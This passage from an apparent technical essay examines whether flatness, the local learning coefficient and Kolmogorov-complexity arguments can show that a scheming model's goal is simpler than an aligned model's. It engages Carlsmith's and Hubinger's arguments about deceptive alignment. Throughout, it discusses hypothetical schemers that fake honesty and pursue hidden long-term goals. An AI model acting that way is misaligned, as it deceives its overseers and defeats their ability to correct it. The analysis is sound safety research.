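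Other repairs treat weights in groups. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) multiplies a layer's squared norm by its largest curvature. If the whole layer grows tenfold, the squared norm rises by a factor of 100 and the curvature falls by the same factor, so the product stays the same. If only one neuron's weights grow, the two changes no longer cancel. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) fixes most of this problem with a measure called relative flatness, which combines a layer's weights and curvatures row by row.

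In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) start from a bound on test error that includes the KL divergence between a distribution around the trained weights and a prior distribution. They choose the spread of these distributions to make the bound as small as possible. Matrix-normalized sharpness uses one spread for each weight matrix, while normalized sharpness uses one for each row and one for each column.

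| Measure | Rescaling whole layers | Rescaling single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature, squared norm | changes | changes |
| Norm times curvature (Petzka and colleagues) | same | changes |
| Relative flatness (Petzka and colleagues) | same | same, except for the neurons feeding the chosen layer; same for those too if one first standardizes their outputs |
| Matrix-normalized sharpness (Tsuzuku and colleagues) | same | changes |
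| Normalized sharpness (Tsuzuku and colleagues) | same | same |
| Elementwise adaptive sharpness (*ASAM*) | same | same |

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) write in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that the repairs published by 2019 work only for whole layers. That claim is too broad, because normalized sharpness was designed for single neurons.

Like rescaling, applying the same rotation to the query and key matrices changes the weights but not the network's behavior. Elementwise adaptive sharpness depends on the size of each individual weight, and the rotation mixes those weights together. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers must treat each family of equivalent weights as a single point.

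Two measures that are both unaffected by rescaling can still rank the same models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. One version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and another equals the largest absolute value. For a model with coefficients (1, 0) and another with (0.6, 0.6), the sums are 1 and 1.2, so the first model is simpler by that measure. The largest absolute values are 1 and 0.6, so the second model is simpler by the other measure.

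### What later tests found

Early tests of the repaired measures were encouraging. Across 110 minima of a small image classifier, relative flatness tracked the gap between training and test performance better than four rival measures. In larger networks trained on partly random labels, normalized sharpness had a correlation of 0.91 with this gap, compared with 0.71 for the plain sum of curvatures.

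Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on more modern networks. Among 56 vision transformers, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, its correlation with test error was near zero or negative. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, the flatter ones did worse on unusual kinds of images. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, which differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on one set of trickier sentences ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness barely predicted these differences, with a correlation of at most 0.04. In several of the experiments, it did correlate with the learning rate (the step size in training).

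A more favorable result comes from Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only later starts doing well on new data. Relative flatness appeared at about the time the networks began to generalize, and networks that the researchers pushed away from flat solutions generalized later. This uses a different measure, and much of it concerns when a network improves, not which of two finished networks is better. Comparing a saint with a schemer is more like comparing the BERT copies, where flatness did badly. (All these tests concern accuracy, and none of them scored a goal.)

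Flatness may measure something other than complexity. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) proves that, for given weight norms and inputs, low sharpness limits how strongly a network's output can respond to small changes in its input. A network with a complicated goal could still respond smoothly to those changes.

### How many parameters does a network use?

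Carlsmith's parameter simplicity needs a rule for counting parameters. A saint and a schemer with the same architecture have the same total number of weights, so the total can't distinguish them. The total can also change when the network's abilities don't. Weight normalization raises it by storing n weights as n numbers for the direction and one for the length, without letting the network do anything new. When Kristiadi and colleagues rewrote a trained network this way and naively recomputed a standard score for comparing models, the score fell from −212.7 to −227.1.

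If we count a parameter as used whenever it isn't zero, the count can change when the network's behavior doesn't. Suppose a tiny attention layer has query weights (1, 0) and key weights (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees turns each into about (0.71, 0.71). The attention scores stay the same, but the number of nonzero weights rises from two to four.

Pruning, which means deleting weights and seeing whether the network still works, seems closer to what "used" means, but the answer depends on the pruning rule. A rule that deletes every weight smaller than 0.5 leaves the network at (1, 1) unchanged but breaks the one at (10, 0.1). A rule based on the rise in loss treats the two alike, since deleting any of the weights raises the loss to ½. But this rule can count redundant neurons as necessary. A network can compute a function with one neuron, or with two neurons that have half the weight each,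 an example that Tsuzuku and colleagues use for another purpose. Deleting either of the two damages the output, even though one would be enough if its weight were doubled.

The inputs the pruner checks also matter, because weights that affect a schemer's behavior only after training will look unused on the training inputs.

One could instead use the smallest number of nonzero weights with which a network of the same architecture can compute the same function. This number is the same for all equivalent networks, but finding it would mean searching through them, which is infeasible for a large model. It also depends on the architecture, much as program length depends on the programming language.

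A count that is easier to compute is the number of independent directions in which a small movement raises the loss, to a second-order approximation. The two-weight network has one such direction at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because the loss is flat in the other direction. The count stays the same under rescaling and under any smooth change of coordinates. The local learning coefficient is a related but more refined measure.

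### Gradient descent has coordinates of its own

A simplicity measure shouldn't have to ignore weight coordinates entirely, because gradient descent depends on them and the measure is supposed to help predict what training produces.

In the two-weight network with a step size of 0.1, each training step near (1, 1) shrinks a small error in the product w1w2 to about 0.8 of its size. Near (10, 0.1), each step flips the error's sign and makes it about nine times as large, so training can't settle there. This optimizer could therefore produce only the first network, even though the two behave identically. In real networks, Zhang and colleagues found that rescaling could change the flatness arbitrarily, but further training quickly brought it back to a typical value.

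Coordinates can also affect which function a network learns. Suppose a model rates objects by the formula

rating = β1 × (1 if gold) + β2 × (1 if a coin),

and every training object is a gold coin with a correct rating of 1. Both weights start at zero and always have the same slope, so small steps of gradient descent take them to ½ and ½. The model gives a gold cupcake a rating of ½.

If we instead store the gold weight as γ = β1/10, the model can still express exactly the same ratings. But the slope with respect to γ is ten times as steep, and changing γ by one unit changes β1 by ten, so β1 now grows a hundred times as fast as β2. Training ends at β1 = 100/101 and β2 = 1/101. The change in units has made the ratings depend almost entirely on gold, with 0.99 for the gold cupcake and 0.01 for a silver coin.

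The reason is that gradient descent looks for the steepest way down per unit of distance, and it measures distance in whatever coordinates the programmer chose. Kristiadi and colleagues make this explicit by writing training with very small steps as

dθ/dt = −G(θ)⁻¹ ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and the matrix G says how long a small step is. For ordinary gradient descent, G is the identity matrix, which is why people leave it out. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities that the network assigns to its outputs. Those don't depend on how anyone labels the weights, so the path of training is the same in all coordinates, exactly for infinitely small steps and approximately for real ones.

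Kristiadi and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient descent also has this property if one transforms G along with the weights. A change of 1 in γ changes β1 by 10, so its squared length should be 100. Dividing the slope for γ by 100 brings the model back to ½ and ½.

Natural gradient descent still wouldn't remove the problem of choosing between goals. On the training objects, the ratings depend only on β1 + β2, so shifting value from "gold" to "coin" has a length of zero. G therefore has no inverse, and the direction of the step is undefined. This usually happens when a network has more weights than it needs. Engineers generally add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make G invertible, but the result then depends on the coordinates again. In the example, it is ½ and ½ if they work with β1, and 100/101 and 1/101 if they work with γ.

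### Invariance restated for weights

So the requirement should be that a score may depend on the starting distribution and on the optimizer's notion of distance, but not on the labels used to write them down. Let f be the function that the weights compute, p the probability density from which training draws its starting weights, and G the optimizer's measure of distance. Let ψ be the new coordinates of the weights θ, and J the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to θ. A score C must satisfy

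C(θ; f, p, G) = C(ψ; f′, p′, G′),

where

- f′(ψ) = f(θ)
- p′(ψ) = p(θ) / |det J|
- G′(ψ) = (J⁻¹)ᵀ G(θ) J⁻¹

The second line keeps the probability of every region the same, and the third keeps the length of every small step the same.

Flatness can meet this requirement if we measure curvature with G⁻¹H instead of H. In the logarithmic coordinates above, the largest value is then 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), the same as in the original coordinates. The measure now depends explicitly on the choice of optimizer. Kristiadi and colleagues treat Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, as having its own G, and find that under this G it reaches much sharper minima than plain stochastic gradient descent.

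The weight norm also has a meaning in these terms. If the starting weights come from a bell curve with variance 1, the density at (1, 1) is about 2 × 10²¹ times the density at (10, 0.1), and the squared norm is a way of expressing this. (A density itself changes with the coordinates, so the comparison has to use volumes measured by G.)

The restated requirement treats some symmetries differently from others. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve with equal variance and training uses plain gradient descent, swapping neurons or rotating the query and key matrices together doesn't change f, p or G, so the score must not change either. The number of nonzero weights fails this test because rotation can change it. Rescaling preserves f but not p or G, so a score may differ between the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

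A score that differs between two networks with the same behavior describes a particular network, not its behavior. To score the behavior, we have to combine every setting of the weights that produces it. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding up the starting probabilities of all these settings. Rescaling one network can't change the total, which already includes all the rescaled versions. The total is also finite, unlike the volume in the argument by Dinh and colleagues, because the starting distribution makes very large weights improbable.

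The choice of p and G is less arbitrary than the choice of a programming language, since every training run has a starting distribution and an optimizer. But it also ties the ranking to that run. One goal may be simpler than another under Adam and more complex under plain gradient descent, so anyone who says that a schemer's goal is simpler has to specify the training setup.

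## Can the shape of the loss around a trained network give a score that does not depend on coordinates?

Flatness depends on how wide the region of good weights is, so rescaling a network changes its flatness. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures how quickly that region shrinks as the definition of "good" gets stricter. This rate is the same in all smooth coordinates.

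### The volume law

Start from weights w* where the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around them. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases, and c is a constant. The law comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It assumes that a power series describes the loss near every point. This assumption can fail at the kink of a rectified neuron.

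A lower λ means that more of the nearby weight settings have low loss, so the network counts as simpler. Specifying the low-loss region within the ball takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so each halving of ε adds λ bits.

Three losses with two weights show how λ varies. Each has a minimum at (0, 0), and the areas are for the square in which both weights run from −1 to 1. (Using a square in place of a ball doesn't affect the exponent.)

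| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl: w1² + w2² | πε | 1 | 0.00000003 |
| Valley: w1² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 0.0004 |
| Degenerate: w1²w2⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 0.08 |

The bowl's region is a disc of radius √ε, and the valley's is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. The degenerate loss has a region that is the same in each quarter of the square, so we can calculate the area where both weights are positive and multiply by four. If w2 is below ε^(1/4), every w1 between 0 and 1 is in the region, which gives an area of ε^(1/4). If w2 is larger, w1 must be below √ε/w2², and integrating this from ε^(1/4) to 1 adds an area of ε^(1/4) − √ε. Multiplying the sum of these two areas by four gives the total in the table.

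If the data determine all d weights of a model, as in the bowl, λ is d/2. For both the bowl and the valley, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss curves. But all the second derivatives of the degenerate loss are zero at the minimum, so counting curved directions gives zero, even though most small movements raise the loss. The LLC takes these increases into account, so it is above zero.

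### Why new coordinates leave λ unchanged

A change of coordinates stretches or squeezes the low-loss region, perhaps by different factors in different places. If the change is smooth and has a smooth inverse, the factor stays between two positive numbers, c1 and c2, throughout a small ball. The new volume therefore lies between c1V(ε) and c2V(ε) for every ε, so the change of coordinates can alter c but not λ or m.

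The same argument applies to the starting distribution, or prior. If the prior's density is smooth and positive at w*, weighting the volume by that density multiplies each small piece by a factor that again lies between two positive numbers.

The network with two weights from the previous section provides a check. Its loss is ½(w1w2 − 1)², which is below ε when the product w1w2 is within √(2ε) of 1. Near a point on the curve of perfect solutions, these weights form a strip of width

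2√(2ε) / √(w1² + w2²).

The strip is 2√ε wide at (1, 1) and about 0.28√ε wide at (10, 0.1), and flatness reflects this sevenfold difference. But both widths shrink in proportion to √ε, so λ is ½ at both points. Starting weights drawn from a bell curve are far denser at (1, 1), but that doesn't affect λ either.

The condition that one can undo the change smoothly is essential. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight w between 0 and 1,

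f(x) = w⁸ f1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f2(x),

where f1 is a very simple function, such as returning the input, and f2 is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f1, and λ is ½. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table, and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ stays tiny over a wide range of weights. By this measure the lookup table is simpler, though its shortest program is far longer. If an engineer stored u = w⁸ instead and drew u from a smooth distribution, both functions would have a λ of ½. Going back from u to w isn't smooth at zero, so the invariance result doesn't apply.

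So λ depends on how an architecture turns weights into functions. Lau and colleagues call their example contrived. They think the weights of a real network may act more like source code than a tuning dial, in which case λ might depend less on the architecture, but they leave the question open.

### From volume to posterior odds

In Bayesian learning, λ affects how probable a network is. Suppose a learner starts with a prior φ over the weights and updates it on n training examples. The posterior probability of the region around w* is proportional to

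Z = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

taken over that region. Weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute little, so Z is roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) when m is 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n,

where the logarithm is natural and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The odds between two regions are e raised to the difference between their free energies.

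Suppose a saint and a schemer have the same training loss, but the schemer's λ is lower by ½. The odds in favor of the schemer are then e^(½ log n) = √n, or 1,000 to 1 at n = 1,000,000. If its λ were lower by 5, the odds would be 10³⁰ to 1. Carlsmith suspects that the differences in simplicity between goals are tiny, but under this formula a difference in λ that is tiny compared with the size of the network can still have a large effect on the odds.

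A small difference in loss can outweigh a difference in λ. Suppose the saint's loss is lower by 0.00001 per example. After 100,000 examples, this contributes 1 to the exponent in the saint's favor, while λ contributes 5.8 in the schemer's favor, so the odds are about 116 to 1 for the schemer. After 1,000,000 examples, the contributions are 10 and 6.9, and the odds are about 22 to 1 for the saint. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) describe such reversals in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*: a more complex solution can become favored as the amount of data grows.

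The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ plays a similar role in stochastic gradient descent but have not proved it.

### Description length without a chosen list of models

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber hoped to link flatness to the number of bits needed to describe a network. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version of this link that uses λ instead of curvature. They consider a two-part code, in which a sender first transmits a probability distribution and then the data, encoded using that distribution. The code's redundancy is how many more bits it uses than a code based on the true distribution.

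The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions that the network can produce, chosen so that every other one it can produce is within a KL divergence of ε from some entry. An entry gets a short codeword if a large volume of weights comes close to producing it:

codeword length = log(total volume / volume of weights within ε of the entry).

A smaller ε makes the codewords longer, and a larger one makes the data more expensive to send. The best choice is proportional to 1/n, and the redundancy is then

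λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

With a million examples, lowering λ by ½ saves about 10 bits. In the method Grünwald and Roos describe, the analyst decides in advance how probable each candidate model is. Here the architecture mostly determines those probabilities, because the codeword lengths come from volumes of weights. The theorem assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues add that their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the training stages that arguments about schemers mostly concern.

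### The compression test on Pythia

If a network sits in a large region of good weights, rounding its weights coarsely should do little harm. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies from many points in training. For each copy, Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight to one of n evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest n that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bent sharply at about that point. Other tolerances gave similar patterns.

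Copies with a higher estimated λ needed more values. The researchers fitted straight lines to this relationship over selected ranges of checkpoints, leaving out the rest, and got an R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This evidence is weaker than the R² makes it seem, because in most of the models both the estimated λ and the number of values needed rose smoothly during training. Any two quantities that rise smoothly over the same period will be highly correlated, and plotting the number of values against the training step gave curves of much the same shape. Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a looser relationship, which leveled off late in training in the largest model.

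The size of the effect doesn't match the theory either. An informal argument in the paper says that the number of bits per weight should grow as

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

At a tolerance of 0.5 the logarithm is 1, which leaves λ/d. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, so for a model with billions of weights the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, a change too small to detect in the experiment. Either the estimates are far too low or something else explains most of the slope. The paper lists "unrealistic values for large networks" among the problems with current estimates. The experiment supports using estimated λ to order checkpoints of one model, but not treating the estimates as accurate values.

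### How researchers estimate λ

Nobody can measure the volume of a region with billions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near w* from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

The number nβ controls how strongly the draws favor low loss, and γ controls how tightly they stay around w*. If γ is small enough to ignore, each direction in which the loss is curved raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) and so adds the correct ½ to the estimate. The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is roughly gradient descent with random noise added at every step.

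Mathematicians have worked out λ for networks without nonlinearities, and the method's estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 1.9 million weights, the estimate of λ was about 1,000, whereas λ would be about 930,000 if the data determined every weight. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

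Lau and colleagues also rescaled two neighboring layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same. But they had to adjust the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the rescaling factor they had just applied, because otherwise the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance which adjustment to make.

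Even perfect sampling doesn't make the estimate invariant. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact result for a quadratic loss. If μ is the curvature in one direction, that direction contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300 for Pythia. With these settings, the estimate for the network with two weights would be about 0.08 at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, and about 0.45 at (10, 0.1), where it is 100.01. The true λ is ½ at both points. The estimates approach ½ only as nβ grows, so in practice they can still depend on scale, even though λ was meant to remove that dependence.

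A large network has directions with a wide range of curvatures, which makes the problem worse. For example, the loss w1² + 0.000001 w2² is strictly a bowl with a λ of 1, but at any tolerance well above 0.000001 it looks like a valley with a λ of ½. Ji and colleagues measured the curvatures of Pythia-1B one component at a time and found no gap between the directions that matter and those that don't. When they made the measurement 100 times finer, the count of directions that matter grew roughly fifteenfold and showed no sign of leveling off. They also found that the usual sampler settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. With a γ large enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the pull toward w*, not the loss.

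### Errors that can reverse a ranking

The usual estimator of λ can rank networks in the wrong order, because the proportion by which it underestimates λ varies between networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two variables, and uses it to check the estimator on small networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. With one fixed choice of sampler settings, the estimates were between 10% and 75% too low. For two-layer networks, the true λ is 0.188 if the neurons cube their input and 0.15 if they raise it to the fourth power, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093, which reverses their order. Better settings might correct this, but nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the settings can't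 be tuned to match it.

The choice of which loss to subtract in the estimator can matter just as much. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tracked five small image classifiers during training. Between the 40th and 100th passes through the data, the average estimate rose from 253 to 373 when Cai subtracted the saved network's loss, as is usual, but fell from 117 to 91 when Cai subtracted the lowest loss the sampler found. Cai proposes a version based on how much the loss varies between the sampler's draws, which needs no reference loss, and corrects it for the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches of data. The corrected version still depends on how far the sampler is allowed to move.

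According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), increasing nβ shrinks the bias slowly, like 1/log(nβ), and makes the estimates noisier because the sampler moves less. In Cai's example, the loss w1²w2² has a true λ of ½, but even exact sampling in his setup would give about 0.43 at an nβ of 10,000.

Researchers mostly choose the settings by checking plots of the sampler's loss to see that it has stabilized. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes this procedure and leaves its robustness to future work. Urdshals and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing checkpoints of a single model under identical settings. Someone comparing a saint with a schemer could also keep the settings identical, but the two networks might differ in curvature, and their estimated λ could then differ even if their true λ were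 the same.

### The price of invariance

The last difficulty comes from the theory itself, so better sampling wouldn't remove it. A smooth, positive prior can't change λ because its density affects only the constant c, and the free-energy formula leaves out log c. Leaving it out is harmless with enough data, since λ log n keeps growing and log c doesn't, but the amount of data required can be absurdly large.

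Suppose a schemer's λ is lower than a saint's by ½ and their losses are equal, but the prior density is 2 × 10²¹ times as high around the saint, the same ratio as between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network. With a million examples, the difference in λ favors the schemer by √n, or 1,000 to 1. Once we include the prior, the odds are about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for the saint. The odds would be even only when √n reached 2 × 10²¹, at about 4 × 10⁴² examples. In a network with billions of weights, small differences in each weight's distance from the center of the bell curve can add up to a much larger prior ratio.

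The LLC meets the restated invariance requirement by leaving out the starting distribution and the optimizer, although both help determine what training produces. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates local volume, a score that includes the starting distribution.

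## Can the complexity of a goal be added to, or subtracted from, the complexity of the rest of the network?

Hubinger's subtraction, which cancels whatever two models share and leaves only their goals, needs additivity. Suppose a saint and a schemer share a world model W and an optimization procedure O but have different goals, G1 and G2. The difference between the two networks is

C(W, O, G1) − C(W, O, G2).

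Hubinger replaces this with C(G1) − C(G2), which is correct only if each goal adds as much complexity to a network as it has by itself. That condition fails when a goal overlaps with the rest of the network. For example, a goal of promoting honesty needs a concept of honesty, but a competent model already has one in its world model, so the goal adds far less complexity to the network than it has by itself.

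### The chain rule for program length

Kolmogorov complexity has a rule for parts that overlap. Let K(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y, and let x* be the shortest program for x. Then

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1).

The second term is the conditional complexity of y, with x* as the machine's extra input. O(1) is an error that stays below some fixed number of bits for every x and y. Peter Gács, Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin worked out this rule in the 1970s. It applies to languages in which no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where one program stops and the next starts.

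Half of the rule is easy to see, because a program can print the pair by running x* and then running the program that gets y from x*. Its length is the sum of those two programs' lengths plus a little code to join them. The other half is that no program for the pair can be much shorter than this. If a machine reads random bits, the chance that it prints some pair containing x is at most a constant times 2^−K(x). Given x*, a program can divide that chance among all the possible y's, which gives each y a codeword of about K(x, y) − K(x) bits.

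For two networks with the same world model, the rule gives

K(W, G1) − K(W, G2) = K(G1 | W*) − K(G2 | W*) + O(1).

The world model cancels, as Hubinger wanted, but it leaves behind the goals' conditional complexities and not their full ones. Suppose a saint's goal takes 1,000,000 bits to describe from scratch and 30 bits given the world model, while a schemer's goal takes 1,000 and 25. Subtracting the full descriptions gives the schemer an advantage of 999,000 bits, but its real advantage is 5 bits. (The optimization procedure works the same way: one adds it to what the machine already has.)

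The error term doesn't cancel, because it can be different for each goal. If it is at most c bits for each, the calculated difference in complexity between the networks can be wrong by up to 2c bits. The constant c comes from joining and dividing programs. Even between Tromp's compact languages, interpreters took more than a hundred bits, so there is little reason to expect c to be only a few bits. The chain rule therefore justifies the subtraction when the goals' conditional complexities are far apart, but not when they differ by 5 bits.

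In a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, RobertKirk uses the overlap to argue against Hubinger's conclusion. To aim for what training rewards, a schemer needs a world model that contains a full specification of the training objective and a pointer to it. If the saint's world model lacks these, the schemer's is more complex and the two world models don't cancel out. If it has them too, the saint's goal can use the same pointer and may then be as simple as the schemer's. Either way, the saint doesn't have the disadvantage that Hubinger's sum gives it.

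### What it costs to point at a concept

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith tries to estimate how large the difference between goals could be. He first considers how many parameters a schemer would save by doing without a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That is at most 10 billion parameters for 10,000 concepts, or a million each. If the simplest schemer's goal took only one parameter, it would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

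Dividing the number of parameters by the number of concepts gives an average, which is an upper limit for honesty only if the other concepts take at least as many parameters as honesty does. Concepts can also share parameters. If every parameter served a hundred concepts, each concept could use a hundred million of them. A weaker estimate still holds, because parameters that serve only one concept are never counted twice and so average at most a million per concept. Dropping a concept would free only the parameters that serve it alone.

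As Carlsmith goes on to say, nobody thinks a schemer could do without the concept of honesty, since it has to understand honesty to fake it. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal, which corresponds to the conditional complexity in the chain rule.

Carlsmith suspects that making a concept the model already has into its goal takes very few extra parameters, and that the number hardly varies between concepts. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect, impermanent and incomplete beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent. But once a model has both concepts, a pointer only has to encode something like "go for that," and it isn't obvious why this should take more parameters for wabi-sabi than for pleasure.

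Some concepts could take fewer bits to point to than others if the model kept its concepts in a database, with the ones that need the least storage at the front. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and sit at location 15, while wabi-sabi might take 10,000 and sit at location 125,355. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so pointing to pleasure would take 13 fewer bits. Carlsmith objects that this argument depends on a specific and unsupported picture of how a network stores and finds its concepts.

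For program length, half of the assumed connection between storage and pointing does hold. A program can always ignore its extra input, so

K(y | x*) ≤ K(y) + O(1),

and a concept with a short description never needs a long pointer. But a concept with a long description may still have a short pointer. The extreme case is the world model as a whole, which takes more bits to describe than any concept in it and yet needs only a very short program to pick out, one that copies everything. The fact that human values are complicated to describe therefore puts no lower limit on the cost of pointing at them.

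An efficient database would give the shortest addresses to the entries that the model looks up most often, not to those that take the least storage. A concept needed once in every 1,000 lookups would get an address of about 10 bits, however much storage it took. Carlsmith considers a version of this, in which concepts that were important in training are easier to pursue. He points out that this would also apply to the specified goal and reward on the episode, because both are especially important in training.

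Real networks may not have addresses at all. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal signals. If a pointer is a set of weights that reads off one direction, it needs one weight per dimension, whether the concept is pleasure or wabi-sabi. One concept might still need more precise weights than the other, since a direction with many close neighbors is easier to confuse with another. Reward may be a concept with close neighbors. Hubinger notes that a model could understand "the reward signal" as the value of a mathematical function or as what is physically stored in some transistors, and a pointer would have to pick out one of these.

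Carlsmith thinks the best version of the argument ignores storage requirements and considers only which concepts are easiest to turn into goals. If the specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward on the episode is at 35,364, a schemer's goal anywhere in the first 100 locations is simpler than both. The binary numbers have 14, 16 and at most 7 digits, so the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits than the saint's and 9 fewer than the reward seeker's. These savings depend on the code, though, because it has to indicate where each address ends. One standard code does this by giving the length of each number before the number itself. The three lengths then become 27, 31 and at most 13 bits, which roughly doubles the savings.

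### The 50-bit estimate

Carlsmith sets an upper limit on the savings, without knowing the order of the database, by supposing that the world model contains 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could become goals. A different 50-bit string for each concept is enough to tell them apart, so an efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal of a well-behaved model has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith presents this as an intuition and expects a detailed version to be tricky.

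The assumption that the well-behaved goal has a pointer of average length matters because there are so many concepts that an encoding could give "human values" a 500-bit pointer without noticeably changing the average. The schemer's savings could then be ten times as large.

The estimate also treats a goal as a single concept. If a model instead builds goals out of 100,000 basic concepts, there are 10^15 ways to choose three of them in order, so Carlsmith's figure covers goals made of about three basic concepts. Three might be enough for "paperclips over the long term". "Follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" might need six, which would take about 100 bits, unless the model already has a single concept for the whole phrase, as it probably would after being trained on it for a long time.

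The schemer's goal also has to extend beyond the episode, and how much complexity this adds is disputed. Hubinger says that making a goal long-term is a short and simple modification. RobertKirk replies that the model must first be able to plan that far ahead, and that some goals only make sense at a particular time, such as wrapping up a task when an episode is about to end. He admits that the second point is sketchy.

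Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training responds to complexity. If every extra bit halved the probability of a network, 50 bits would amount to odds of about 10^15 to 1, even though it is a negligible share of a trillion parameters. Hubinger thinks that if training favored deceptive models by 10 bits, engineers could perhaps compensate with something as simple as combining several models, whereas 10,000 bits might require them to redesign training completely. On his scale, 50 bits is a real but manageable disadvantage. Carlsmith's comparison with the size of the model doesn't settle this, because the parameters the two networks share cancel when the two are compared.

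### When learning coefficients add up

The local learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls, has its own rules for combining parts. Lin (2011), in *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, proves two of them, building on Watanabe's theory. Let A(x) and B(y) be losses that are never negative and depend on separate sets of weights, x and y. Then

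- λ of A(x) + B(y) is λ_A + λ_B
- λ of A(x) × B(y) is the smaller of λ_A and λ_B

Lin uses a convention that doubles every coefficient, but this makes no difference to either rule.

The sum rule follows from the way a Bayesian learner weighs regions of weights. The integral of e^(−n(A+B)) is the integral of e^(−nA) times the integral of e^(−nB). These shrink like n^(−λ_A) and n^(−λ_B), so their product shrinks like n^(−(λ_A+λ_B)). The product rule follows from another definition of λ, as the smallest z for which the integral of loss^(−z) near the minimum is infinite. When the loss is A × B, this integral is also a product of two integrals, so as z increases, it becomes infinite as soon as either one does.

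The losses in the previous section's table follow these rules. The bowl w1² + w2² has a λ of ½ + ½ = 1. The factors of w1²w2⁴ have coefficients of ½ and ¼, so its λ is the smaller of the two, ¼.

The sum rule would justify Hubinger's subtraction if the loss were a sum of two terms, one depending only on the world model's weights and the other depending only on the goal's weights. The loss is an average over training examples, so this would happen if some examples tested only the world model and the rest tested only the goal.

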